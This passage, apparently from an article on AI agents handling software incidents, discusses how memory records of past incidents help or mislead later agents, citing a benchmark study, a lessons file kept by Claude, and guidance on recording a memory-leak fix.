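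Records of past incidents can make checks more specific. When Li and colleagues gave their system the reports from an earlier run of SREGym, it repaired the faults 38% faster. But the earlier run used the same benchmark, so some of the speedup may have come from reports that gave away the answers. Zhao and colleagues examined five other systems with some form of memory and found no evidence that any of them resolved later incidents with less effort.

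Memory can also preserve a bad habit, because a careless record could mislead the next agent just as a careless note in training data might. Even an accurate record can go out of date. Li and colleagues give the example of a service that once crashed without a certain setting. If a redesign removes the need for that setting, an agent with the old record may waste time on it or even put it back.

The better records specify what an agent should read. Anthropic's Claude keeps a file of lessons from every resolved incident and reads it at the start of each investigation. In one entry, Claude wrote "query the data first, then theorize" after an engineer had drawn a conclusion from a settings file without looking at the measurements.

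To leave a useful record of the leaking cart service, the agent would note that memory grew by one kilobyte per request, that a restart kept the service running for 56 minutes, and that the code still needs correcting. It should also name the release that will fix the leak, so that someone can delete the record afterwards. The agent should write the record only after the late check, because after one minute it would have recorded that the restart worked.
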